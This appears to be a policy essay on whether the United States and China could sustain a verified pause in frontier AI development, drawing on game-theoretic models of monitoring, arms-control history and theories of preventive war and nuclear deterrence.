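In Gan's example, a pause that both states keep is worth 2.5 to each, and a race is worth 1 to each. A breakout that goes unanswered is worth 3.2 to the cheater and 0.6 to the state that waits. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other state restarts and both race. Compared with keeping the pause, a cheater therefore gains 0.7 if it is not caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is, so cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught in time is below about 32%.

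The monitoring needed to reach 32% is 0.383 divided by the window in months. Each state pays 27 per unit of monitoring and gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than 0.0556 units. That is enough as long as the window is at least 6.89 months, which it is until month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost each state more than the agreement is worth to it.

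The date is sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs twice as much, the states can't support an agreement even at the start. If it costs half as much, they can support one through month 31.8. By then so little of Gan's 36-month pause remains that a new breakout could not succeed before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. The date also moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme.

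An agreement can last longer if it requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and lets inspectors verify that it does. Matched research makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both states, though it doesn't slow a breakout. Both then have less reason to cheat and will pay more for inspection. Gan estimates that matched research would cut the risk of catastrophe during cooperation by about a third, which would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

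Even that is short compared with some proposals. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and its plan includes a five-year pause with AI at the level of top human experts. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, voluntary cooperation would fail less than a third of the way through that pause.

A government might also find Gan's standard of deterrence too weak. At the 32% threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68% of the time, and the agreement holds only because the rival judges that the gamble isn't worth it. To keep the chance of success below 10% at the start of the pause, the states would need about three and a half times the monitoring that either would pay for. A government that relied on cheap inspections would be badly exposed if it had underestimated how much its rival valued a breakout.

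### Rivals that are nearly equal

Near-equal rivals have less time to respond to cheating, which is a difficulty for Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's argument that a close race is the time for a truce. In Gan's main example, the follower does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow and relies on diffusion for the rest. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either state would pay for at the baseline price. At half that price they could start an agreement, since the window would then need to be only 3.45 months.

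China is probably stronger than the follower in the main example. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 Nvidia H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's compute, so the total would be near 2 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The two figures use different units, but they suggest that China has roughly a tenth of America's compute or more. In Gan's variations, a follower whose own research matches about 7% of the leader's compute can support an agreement until month 8.0, and one at about 18% only until month 2.5. If the other assumptions held, a pause between the United States and China might last months rather than years.

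When two states have the same capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. How long they can support an agreement depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In Gan's example, they can never support one if six months of full-speed progress is enough. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, they can support an agreement until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, they can do so until month 22.8. Leaders who believe a small lead would settle the contest have more to gain from cheating and less time to stop a rival who cheats.

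### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and acknowledges that there is no evidence for setting the values of survival and strategic control. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the 81% share for diffusion follows from them. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. For these reasons, the month 18.9 figure is not a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable, because the window shrank in every case Gan tried where it was positive.

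The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both states race, but Gan's simulation of AI development puts it at 80%. With the simulated risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first keep waiting, because joining the race would be too dangerous. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader can credibly threaten to join it, and the states can support an agreement until month 10.4. If the simulation starts from a much lower risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation fails by month 0.1. An agreement therefore requires a race dangerous enough to be worth avoiding, but not so dangerous that the leader would refuse to join it if the follower cheated.

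The value of a breakout is also uncertain. Gan counts the leader's position as lost once the follower overtakes the frozen frontier. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36 months while its rival races still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster. A temporary lead is worth cheating for only if the follower can use it before the leader reaches that milestone, for example to disable the leader's programme.

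Gan's results are also too optimistic because the price of monitoring counts only resources and leaves out the harm a state suffers when inspection reveals secrets a rival could exploit. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states have long feared nuclear inspectors might conduct industrial espionage, so they escort inspectors and check their equipment. In Gan's example, the states can't support an agreement even at the start once the price of monitoring exceeds 47, which is 74% above the baseline. If each unit of inspection also exposed secrets worth three-quarters of the baseline price, the states would be past that limit.

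### If the agreement also limits compute

The window shrinks because the follower's research capacity keeps growing, so an obvious remedy is to limit compute as well. According to Gan's equations, if that capacity stopped growing when the pause began, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up at any date, and the window would stop shrinking. Halving the growth would keep the window above 6.89 months for more than 37 months, which is longer than the pause in the example.

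A freeze on new chips would not save an agreement between states with equal compute. A follower six months behind with the leader's compute would still catch up in about five months, which is too little time for the agreement to hold at Gan's baseline price of monitoring. The terms could therefore be hard to negotiate, since a freeze at present levels would preserve the American advantage in chips and the longer response window it provides, but China might demand the right to catch up first. Both states would also give up the commercial value of the chips they did not build, so they would gain less from cooperating and be willing to pay less for inspection.

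Few proposals go this far. Two of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would cap chip production. The AI Futures Project's plan would let compute grow and try to slow the improvement of algorithms instead. A commenter on its announcement preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily while algorithms continued to advance, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

Sending every new chip to a monitored site might preserve the time left to respond without capping a country's total compute. Gan's follower uses all its research capacity to cheat, but a state under inspection would risk quick discovery if it diverted its declared data centres. A secret programme would have to rely mainly on chips unknown to inspectors. If all new chips were monitored, that hidden stock would stop growing even as the country's total compute rose. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is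 currently feasible because so few firms make advanced chips and the equipment for them.

Tracking new chips would do nothing about those already hidden when the agreement began. Better algorithms would also let the same hidden chips do more, so the time left to respond could keep shrinking even if the amount of compute didn't grow. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of declared sites does.

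## Why rivals resist inspection, and how arms treaties have held

Inspectors who check whether a state is complying with a treaty usually learn other things too. A visit to a missile factory may reveal how many permitted missiles it makes, and a visit to a base may show how to attack it. The resulting harm to the inspected state is called the security cost of transparency. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this harm is the main obstacle to arms control.

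The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals who agreed on limits could keep the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for their failure to agree, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A state that wanted to prove its compliance could let its rival inspect, so inspection itself must be dangerous in some way.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

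In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and another tries to detect it. In each period, an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability *p*. The monitoring state rewards restraint with concessions. The most it can offer is *S*, the amount the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *W* is how much better off the cheater would be with its new weapons than after being caught. In simplified notation that ignores the discounting of future gains, the other state can deter secret arming only if

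[*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*]*S* ≥ *qW* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. A cheater loses the reward if monitors catch the attempt before it succeeds, or if it succeeds and the new weapons become known. The right side is what the state expects to gain from trying.

For example, suppose *S* is 2, *W* is 10 and *k* is 0.2. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors must be able to detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If the chance is 15%, they must be able to detect at least 59%. A technology that a state can develop quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

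Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough monitoring by themselves. Where they don't, the state has to admit inspectors, but it will refuse access beyond the point where its rival would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the bargain. If that limit came at 50% detection in the example, a deal would be possible when arming had a 10% chance of success but not when it had a 15% chance.

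Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would see any cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. This result may not carry over to AI, because it assumes that a state can arm only a little before its rival reacts and that the budget for inspectors is negligible. In Gan's model of a pause, slow responses and expensive monitoring end the agreement.

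Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Inspectors needed access to presidential palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, though he no longer had any. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. That is probably too strong, since the invasion went ahead even though UN inspectors had entered the palaces in the last months before it.

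Between the world wars, Britain wanted to hide that some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", as the Admiralty put it in 1932. If inspections of armies and air forces had revealed this, France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them, and the great powers limited these ships without inspections. They reached no agreement on land or air forces.

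The best example of a bargain that satisfied both sides is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers, so the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections in their own factories either. They then proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

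### Three inspections or seven

Talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests failed over the number of on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Soviet officials saw compulsory visits as a licence to spy.

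Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not findings from seismology, and Washington had once asked for 20. Either number might have achieved little. Suppose 100 ambiguous tremors occurred in a year and ten were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 27% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Reaching the 67% that deterred cheating in the earlier example would take ten inspections. Real inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors, but they might also have visited the site of a test and found nothing.

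The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because verifying a ban on them would have required inspections. Both superpowers then moved their testing underground and carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963.

This outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, but domestic politics also helped determine how much inspection was enough. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's account of a dispute over whether a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a ban assumed the best conditions for a cheater and treated any remaining chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. Critics of a limit on AI training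 could do the same with every new idea for hiding a data centre.

### Secrets that can be copied

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for limiting a technology's military uses depend mostly on two properties: how easily outsiders can distinguish them from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of a state's economy and armed forces. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more information unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely integrated.

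Large AI data centres are easy to find, but their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and inspections can expose a state's weaknesses. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks how much computing went into a training run could also learn how fast the state can mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks are, which would help a government plan sabotage or an air strike.

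AI inspections carry a risk that missile inspections did not, because an inspector who copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) has the model itself. A few sentences about a better training method could also save a rival months of work. These losses would fall mainly on whichever state was ahead, currently the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed society more than one with a free press and privately owned facilities, so China would probably worry more about exposing things other than its models and training methods.

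Some agreements would require inspectors to know where every copy of a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the model's weights to a particular data centre under strict security. But a foreign government would need to verify that security, so the owner would have to explain its defences to the rival most likely to attack them.

A limit on computing power would require much less access, since inspectors could count chips and check records of their use without seeing the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes methods meant to keep company and state secrets confidential during such checks. Daley doubts they would remove the problem. A series of innocuous reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had AI good enough to extract more from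 them. Better analysis can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, because states that fear it will share less, and the other side will then have more doubt about compliance and demand more access.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about a ban on superintelligence than about limits on AI in general. They think a project to build superintelligence would look different from most civilian AI work and would not yet be part of the wider economy. States could also keep its training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI. If avoiding a race is as valuable as they believe, governments should be willing to lose some secrets to do it. This separation is the weak point, because the companies that might build superintelligence also sell AI to businesses and governments. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training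 over many sites or do it with far fewer chips.

### Four agreements under strain

If fear of a rival breaks treaties, there should be evidence of that fear in the cases where treaties broke. Secret cheating, in which a state violates a treaty while claiming to keep it, differs from open withdrawal and from a lapse, in which a treaty expires and nothing replaces it. The four cases below are contrasting examples, not a representative sample.

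| Agreement | How it failed | Fear of a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Secret Soviet cheating | Soviet officials suspected that the United States was cheating too |
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Open Japanese withdrawal, announced in 1934 | Japanese officers feared American naval superiority |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Secret Russian cheating, then open American withdrawal in 2019 | Washington worried about Russian missiles and also Chinese ones |
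| New START, 2010 | Partial Russian suspension in 2023, lapse in 2026 | Washington wanted limits that covered China's growing arsenal |

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union cheated on it almost from the start. Within about two years of signing, the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax and plague. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought President Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no active programme. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents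 had fed Moscow false reports that the American programme continued in secret.

Fear of American cheating probably made the Soviet programme easier to justify, but it was not the only cause. The programme dated from the 1920s, and Soviet scientists who wanted money for molecular biology also had reason to support it. Inspections might have corrected Moscow's belief about the United States, but reciprocal inspections would also have exposed Biopreparat. Later attempts to add inspections failed. Daley lists disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls as obstacles, and the United States rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001 partly to protect its own biodefence work.

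Japan withdrew from the interwar naval treaties mostly in the open. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited Japan to 60% of America's battleship tonnage, and the London treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. Some Japanese cruisers exceeded their permitted weight, but the British Admiralty was not much concerned about small excesses because it expected spies to notice large ones. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and it walked out of the next naval conference after the other powers refused it naval equality.

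Both sides of the argument in Tokyo had feared American strength. The navy minister accepted the limits in 1922 because he thought Japan would lose an unrestricted building race against American industry, while his opponents thought a fleet limited to 60% would lose a war. The danger was much the same in 1934, but by then the opponents controlled the navy. Coe and Vaynman likewise attribute Japan's exit to political change there. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that such upheavals can also make agreements possible.

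The INF Treaty lasted much longer. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and inspections ended in 2001 as planned. According to US intelligence, Russia began developing a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s. It said Russia tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and at shorter range from a mobile one, and so developed a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile-defence launchers in Europe. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the same kind of missile.

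New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin formally suspended inspections and data exchanges but promised to respect the numerical limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that the US State Department later judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, without any large-scale violation. The limits therefore largely held for three years without inspections, while the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia.

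New START's limits expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had proposed that both sides informally respect them for another year, and Trump had called this a "good idea". *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally replied. Trump wanted a new treaty, and American officials wanted to address China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China's disarmament ambassador said China would not join negotiations "at this stage". Six days after the limits expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within them as long as the United States did.

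Little has replaced the treaty since. In August an unnamed source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war, according to Chinese and Russian accounts (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). They also promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. One analyst noted that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations (quoted in Cole 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*).

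Experts disagree about how much New START's expiry matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that the two sides could plan for the worst case and expand their nuclear arsenals if they can't agree to keep the limits. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* denies that the expiry signals a coming arms race, though it also recommends a larger and more diverse American arsenal. Limits without a treaty in force have some precedent. SALT II, signed in 1979, never took effect, but both superpowers broadly observed its ceilings until the United States openly exceeded them in 1986.

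China's weapons helped end both nuclear treaties, although China belonged to neither. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would at least include the two leading competitors. It could still be strained if another country caught up, or if either government suspected the other of using a third country's data centres.

### What a good record proves

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance with treaties may only show that the treaties require little. They were responding to Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had argued that states keep most of their treaty promises, and that punishment matters little because violations usually come from vague wording or a lack of capacity. Downs and his colleagues measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. The deeper the agreement,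 the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to stop it.

In New START's last years, Russia may have stayed near 1,550 warheads because it had no use for more, in which case the treaty deserves little credit. Biden and Xi's statement on human control of nuclear weapons is an even easier promise to keep if neither government wanted to let a machine decide to use them. Years of compliance with it would then be almost no evidence of whether either government would keep to a limit on frontier AI that required it to give up something it wanted.

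Beth Simmons found contrary evidence in 2000. Governments that had accepted a legal duty to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein objected that governments already inclined to comply were more likely to accept the duty. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries that had and hadn't accepted it, and still found that acceptance had an effect.

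Currency rules are very different from arms control, but some arms treaties also changed what states did. The INF Treaty made both sides destroy missiles they had recently paid for. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade under the naval treaties, while continuing to arm in other ways. So deep agreements can work for a time. But if Downs and his colleagues were right about deep agreements in general, a pause in frontier AI would need strong penalties for cheating, because both governments would have to give up something they badly want.

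### The Chinese and American records

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the American think tank the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They say American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure China ignored it. China is also behind, so it would benefit from slowing everyone down. The institute adds in a separate paper (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) that the United States tends to keep agreements long after its opponents have stopped doing so.

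Their evidence of Chinese evasion comes from trade agreements, and they could have cited more. In 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra amount, though the pandemic disrupted trade in those years. A closer parallel to AI is Xi and Barack Obama's 2015 promise not to support hacking to steal commercial secrets. The security firm FireEye found the next year that Chinese intrusions had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

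China has a thinner record on arms control itself because it has accepted few limits on its weapons. In 2020 the US State Department raised concerns that activity at China's nuclear test site might be inconsistent with its moratorium on testing, which Beijing denied. This suspicion is weaker evidence of noncompliance than the Soviet record on biological weapons. None of these cases establishes what China intends to do about an AI treaty. Its lag in AI could favor compliance, because a state that expects to lose an unrestricted race has a reason to keep a limit as well as to sign one.

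Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty after the First World War. But Coe and Vaynman found that British and French officials thought the intrusive supervision of Germany had worked, and that the British grew worried as it was withdrawn. The case supports lasting inspections at least as strongly as it supports having no treaty.

The United States has a better record of avoiding secret violations than of staying in agreements. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights, in 2020. It also left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Its record on secret violations is not perfect either. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed classified biodefence projects, including a replica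 of a Soviet germ bomb, that some arms control experts thought violated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The government maintained that the projects were defensive and therefore legal.

Chinese negotiators thus have reason to fear an American withdrawal, just as Americans do Chinese evasion. Inspections would do little about withdrawal. Treaties usually require advance notice of it, and the INF and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties required six months. That is a short time for weapons that take years to develop and deploy, but in Gan's example it is one state's entire lead over the other.

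## Striking before a rival pulls ahead

A government that does not trust a treaty to restrain its rival could launch a preventive attack on the rival's AI programme before falling behind. Whether an attack would be rational depends mainly on how far and how quickly power is about to shift, and on how much damage a war would do.

### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides value, so two states that could foresee the result would both do better to agree on it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight anyway. One reason is that they hide their strength and determination from each other. But Fearon showed that war can also break out between states with no secrets, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future power. Political scientists call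 this the commitment problem.

Suppose the United States were about to gain a large military lead through AI. It could promise never to use that lead to extract concessions from China over Taiwan or trade, and both countries might prefer such a promise to a war. But nobody could make the United States keep its word once it had the lead, and China would know this in advance. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect a later attack. It doesn't have to think its rival is unusually aggressive either, since any government is tempted to ask for more when it can get more.

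In 1914, German leaders feared falling behind Russia as its army grew. Russia could have promised to respect Austria-Hungary's interests in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But the fear made them more willing to risk war. Fear of falling behind in AI might work in the same way. A government that would never start a conflict by bombing data centres might still take more risks in a dispute over Taiwan if it expected to be much weaker in two years.

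Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could convince its rival that it would later fight rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would not need to fight now.

### How large a shift makes war worthwhile

In a simple model, two states are dividing something worth 1 in total, and one of them is about to become weaker relative to the other. The period before the shift accounts for 1 − *δ* of the value, and the period after it for *δ*. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, and after the shift with probability *p* − *Δ*. The winner takes everything, but fighting causes losses of *c* to the declining state and *k* to the rising state.

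If the declining state fights now, it expects *p* − *c*. To persuade it not to, the rising state can give up everything until the shift, which is worth 1 − *δ*. It can promise less for the time afterwards. By then it could get 1 − *p* + *Δ* − *k* by fighting, so it would never settle for less, and the declining state could keep at most *p* − *Δ* + *k*. The best peace the declining state can hope for is therefore worth:

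(1 − *δ*) + *δ*(*p* − *Δ* + *k*)

War is worth more than this when:

*δΔ* > (1 − *δ*)(1 − *p*) + *c* + *δk*

The left side is the fall in the declining state's chance of winning, weighted by how much the future matters. The right side is what the rising state can offer for peace, which is an extra share before the shift plus the costs both states save by not fighting.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell derived the same condition for a war that destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, so that *c* equals *pd* and *k* equals (1 − *p* + *Δ*)*d*. When *δ* is close to 1, the condition reduces to *Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*. A war that destroyed a fifth of the prize would then be worthwhile only to prevent a fall of more than 25 percentage points in the state's chance of winning, and if the war destroyed half the prize, no fall would be large enough to justify it.

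If *δ* is 0.9, *p* is 0.5 and war costs each state 0.1, the declining state should fight only if its chance of winning will soon fall by more than about 0.27. If war costs each state 0.3, the fall has to exceed about 0.69, which is impossible because a 50% chance of winning can fall by at most 0.5.

These thresholds assume that the rising state will later be as generous as it can credibly promise to be. In Fearon's model, the rising state instead makes all the demands and leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, *p* − *Δ* − *c*. In the notation used here, his condition for war is *δΔ* > (1 − *δ*)(1 − *p* + *c*), which is much easier to meet.

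| Cost of war to each state | Fall needed if the rising state is later as generous as it can be | Fall needed if it later takes all it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | Impossible (0.69) | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | Impossible (0.90) | Impossible |

In the last column, the cost of war hardly matters until it is very high, because the declining state bears it whether it fights now or gives up as much later under the threat of war. When the cost is 0.4, fighting is worth only 0.1, which the declining state could get from the period before the shift even if it surrendered everything afterwards. Between the two columns, the outcome depends on how the rising state will bargain, which the declining state can't control.

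The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If war leaves each state 0.1 worse off, a single fall of 0.4 leads to war even when the rising state is generous. If the same fall comes in four steps of 0.1, a generous rising state can prevent war with concessions before each step. Gradual progress in AI is therefore less likely to provoke an attack than a sudden leap that brings the same advantage.

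### What nuclear weapons change

An all-out nuclear war would harm both states more than losing almost anything they could be fighting over. Even a government that thought its survival was at stake would gain nothing from a war it knew would destroy it. Preventive war between nuclear powers therefore makes sense only to a government that expects the fighting to stay limited.

Suppose a strike on data centres would cost each state 0.05 if it stayed limited and 1 if it led to nuclear war. With a 5% chance of escalation, the average cost is about 0.1, and a fall of about 0.27 would justify the strike even if the rising state would be generous later. Above a 17% chance of escalation, no fall is large enough to justify it. If the rising state would take all it could, that limit rises to about 37%. A government confident that it could control escalation might therefore attack when a more cautious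 one would not.

A limited strike would also achieve less than a war does in the model, where the winner settles the dispute for good. Bombing data centres would only delay the rival's programme until the rival rebuilt them. To stop the programme permanently, the attacker would probably have to repeat the strikes or defeat the rival's government, and either would make escalation more likely.

The United States considered preventive war in the early nuclear age and decided against it. In 1953, when the country still had a much larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union, President Dwight Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring Moscow indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, the United States would have to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment.

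Powell quotes the letter to illustrate that a state may attack even without a shift in power, because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. An expensive AI race with no end in sight could create the same motive. But the United States went on paying to deter the Soviet Union for nearly four decades.

Nuclear weapons also limit how much a state loses by falling behind. A country with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, can credibly threaten to fight for its survival even if its rival has a better economy and stronger conventional forces. This largely solves the commitment problem over survival, because the declining state doesn't have to rely on its rival's promises. An AI lead would be far more dangerous if it could remove this capability.

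### Whether an AI lead could be decisive

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could endanger deterrence. A longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, explains how. Without needing any new physics, the attacker would use AI to automate most of the design and engineering work, making known but unaffordable technologies cheap enough to build in large numbers.

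In peacetime, most of a country's nuclear weapons are in places its rivals know about, such as silos, ports, airfields and the garrisons of its mobile launchers. The exceptions are a few submarines at sea. An attacker that found those submarines could hit everything else with missiles fired from near the coast. These missiles can reach inland targets in under ten minutes, but Pimpale estimates that leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a response.

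The attacker would still have to shoot down whatever survived, and current defences are far too weak to do so. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only 11, with a 37% chance that at least one got through (assuming each shot succeeds or fails independently). A single Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles. Pimpale thinks cheaper engineering could let a superpower buy thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 orbital ones within its normal defence budget.

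*AI and International Security* (Jason Pruet, Anna Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, uses submarines to illustrate, not forecast, what faster research could mean. In its example, AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before by 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol, the science of finding them would be fifty years ahead of where their designers expected it to be when the submarines retired. The paper lists the possibility of a decisive advantage among the questions that AI developers should help to answer.

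Fearon has since argued, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even a state with AGI could neither rely on a disarming first strike nor build a perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to succeed the first time, at enormous scale, without a realistic test. The defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

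Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani took up the same question in Foreign Affairs in 2025. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with them for 80,000 Hours, quotes their view that a state which used AI to undermine nuclear deterrence could become "unrivalled in its capabilities to threaten, coerce and dominate". They leave open whether AI will provide those capabilities. Their article and other work suggest that an attacker would have to meet several demanding technical conditions to reduce the expected retaliation to a level it would accept. Success in one area would not be enough, since even perfect tracking of submarines would be of little use against mobile launchers that had already left their garrisons.

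Jacob Stokes argues in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, that a state with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival. It would have to apply the technology to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. Armed forces can be especially slow to do this. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on how well the military can absorb it.

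*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* extends the argument to conventional war. Militaries adapt to their opponents, so even a perfect intelligence would have few chances of an easy victory. AGI would face many of the same obstacles that make wars between great powers hard to win decisively. If policymakers accept this, they have less reason to race in secret or to attack a rival that is ahead.

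Powell concedes a more general reason for doubt in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. A shift in power large enough to cause a preventive war may seem unlikely because a state that is losing ground can spend more on arms. A country that fell behind in AI could build more warheads, keep more submarines at sea or move its launchers more often, which might be much easier than catching up. Pimpale accepts that such measures would help but thinks the leader could use its faster research to overcome them before the defender could invent new ones.

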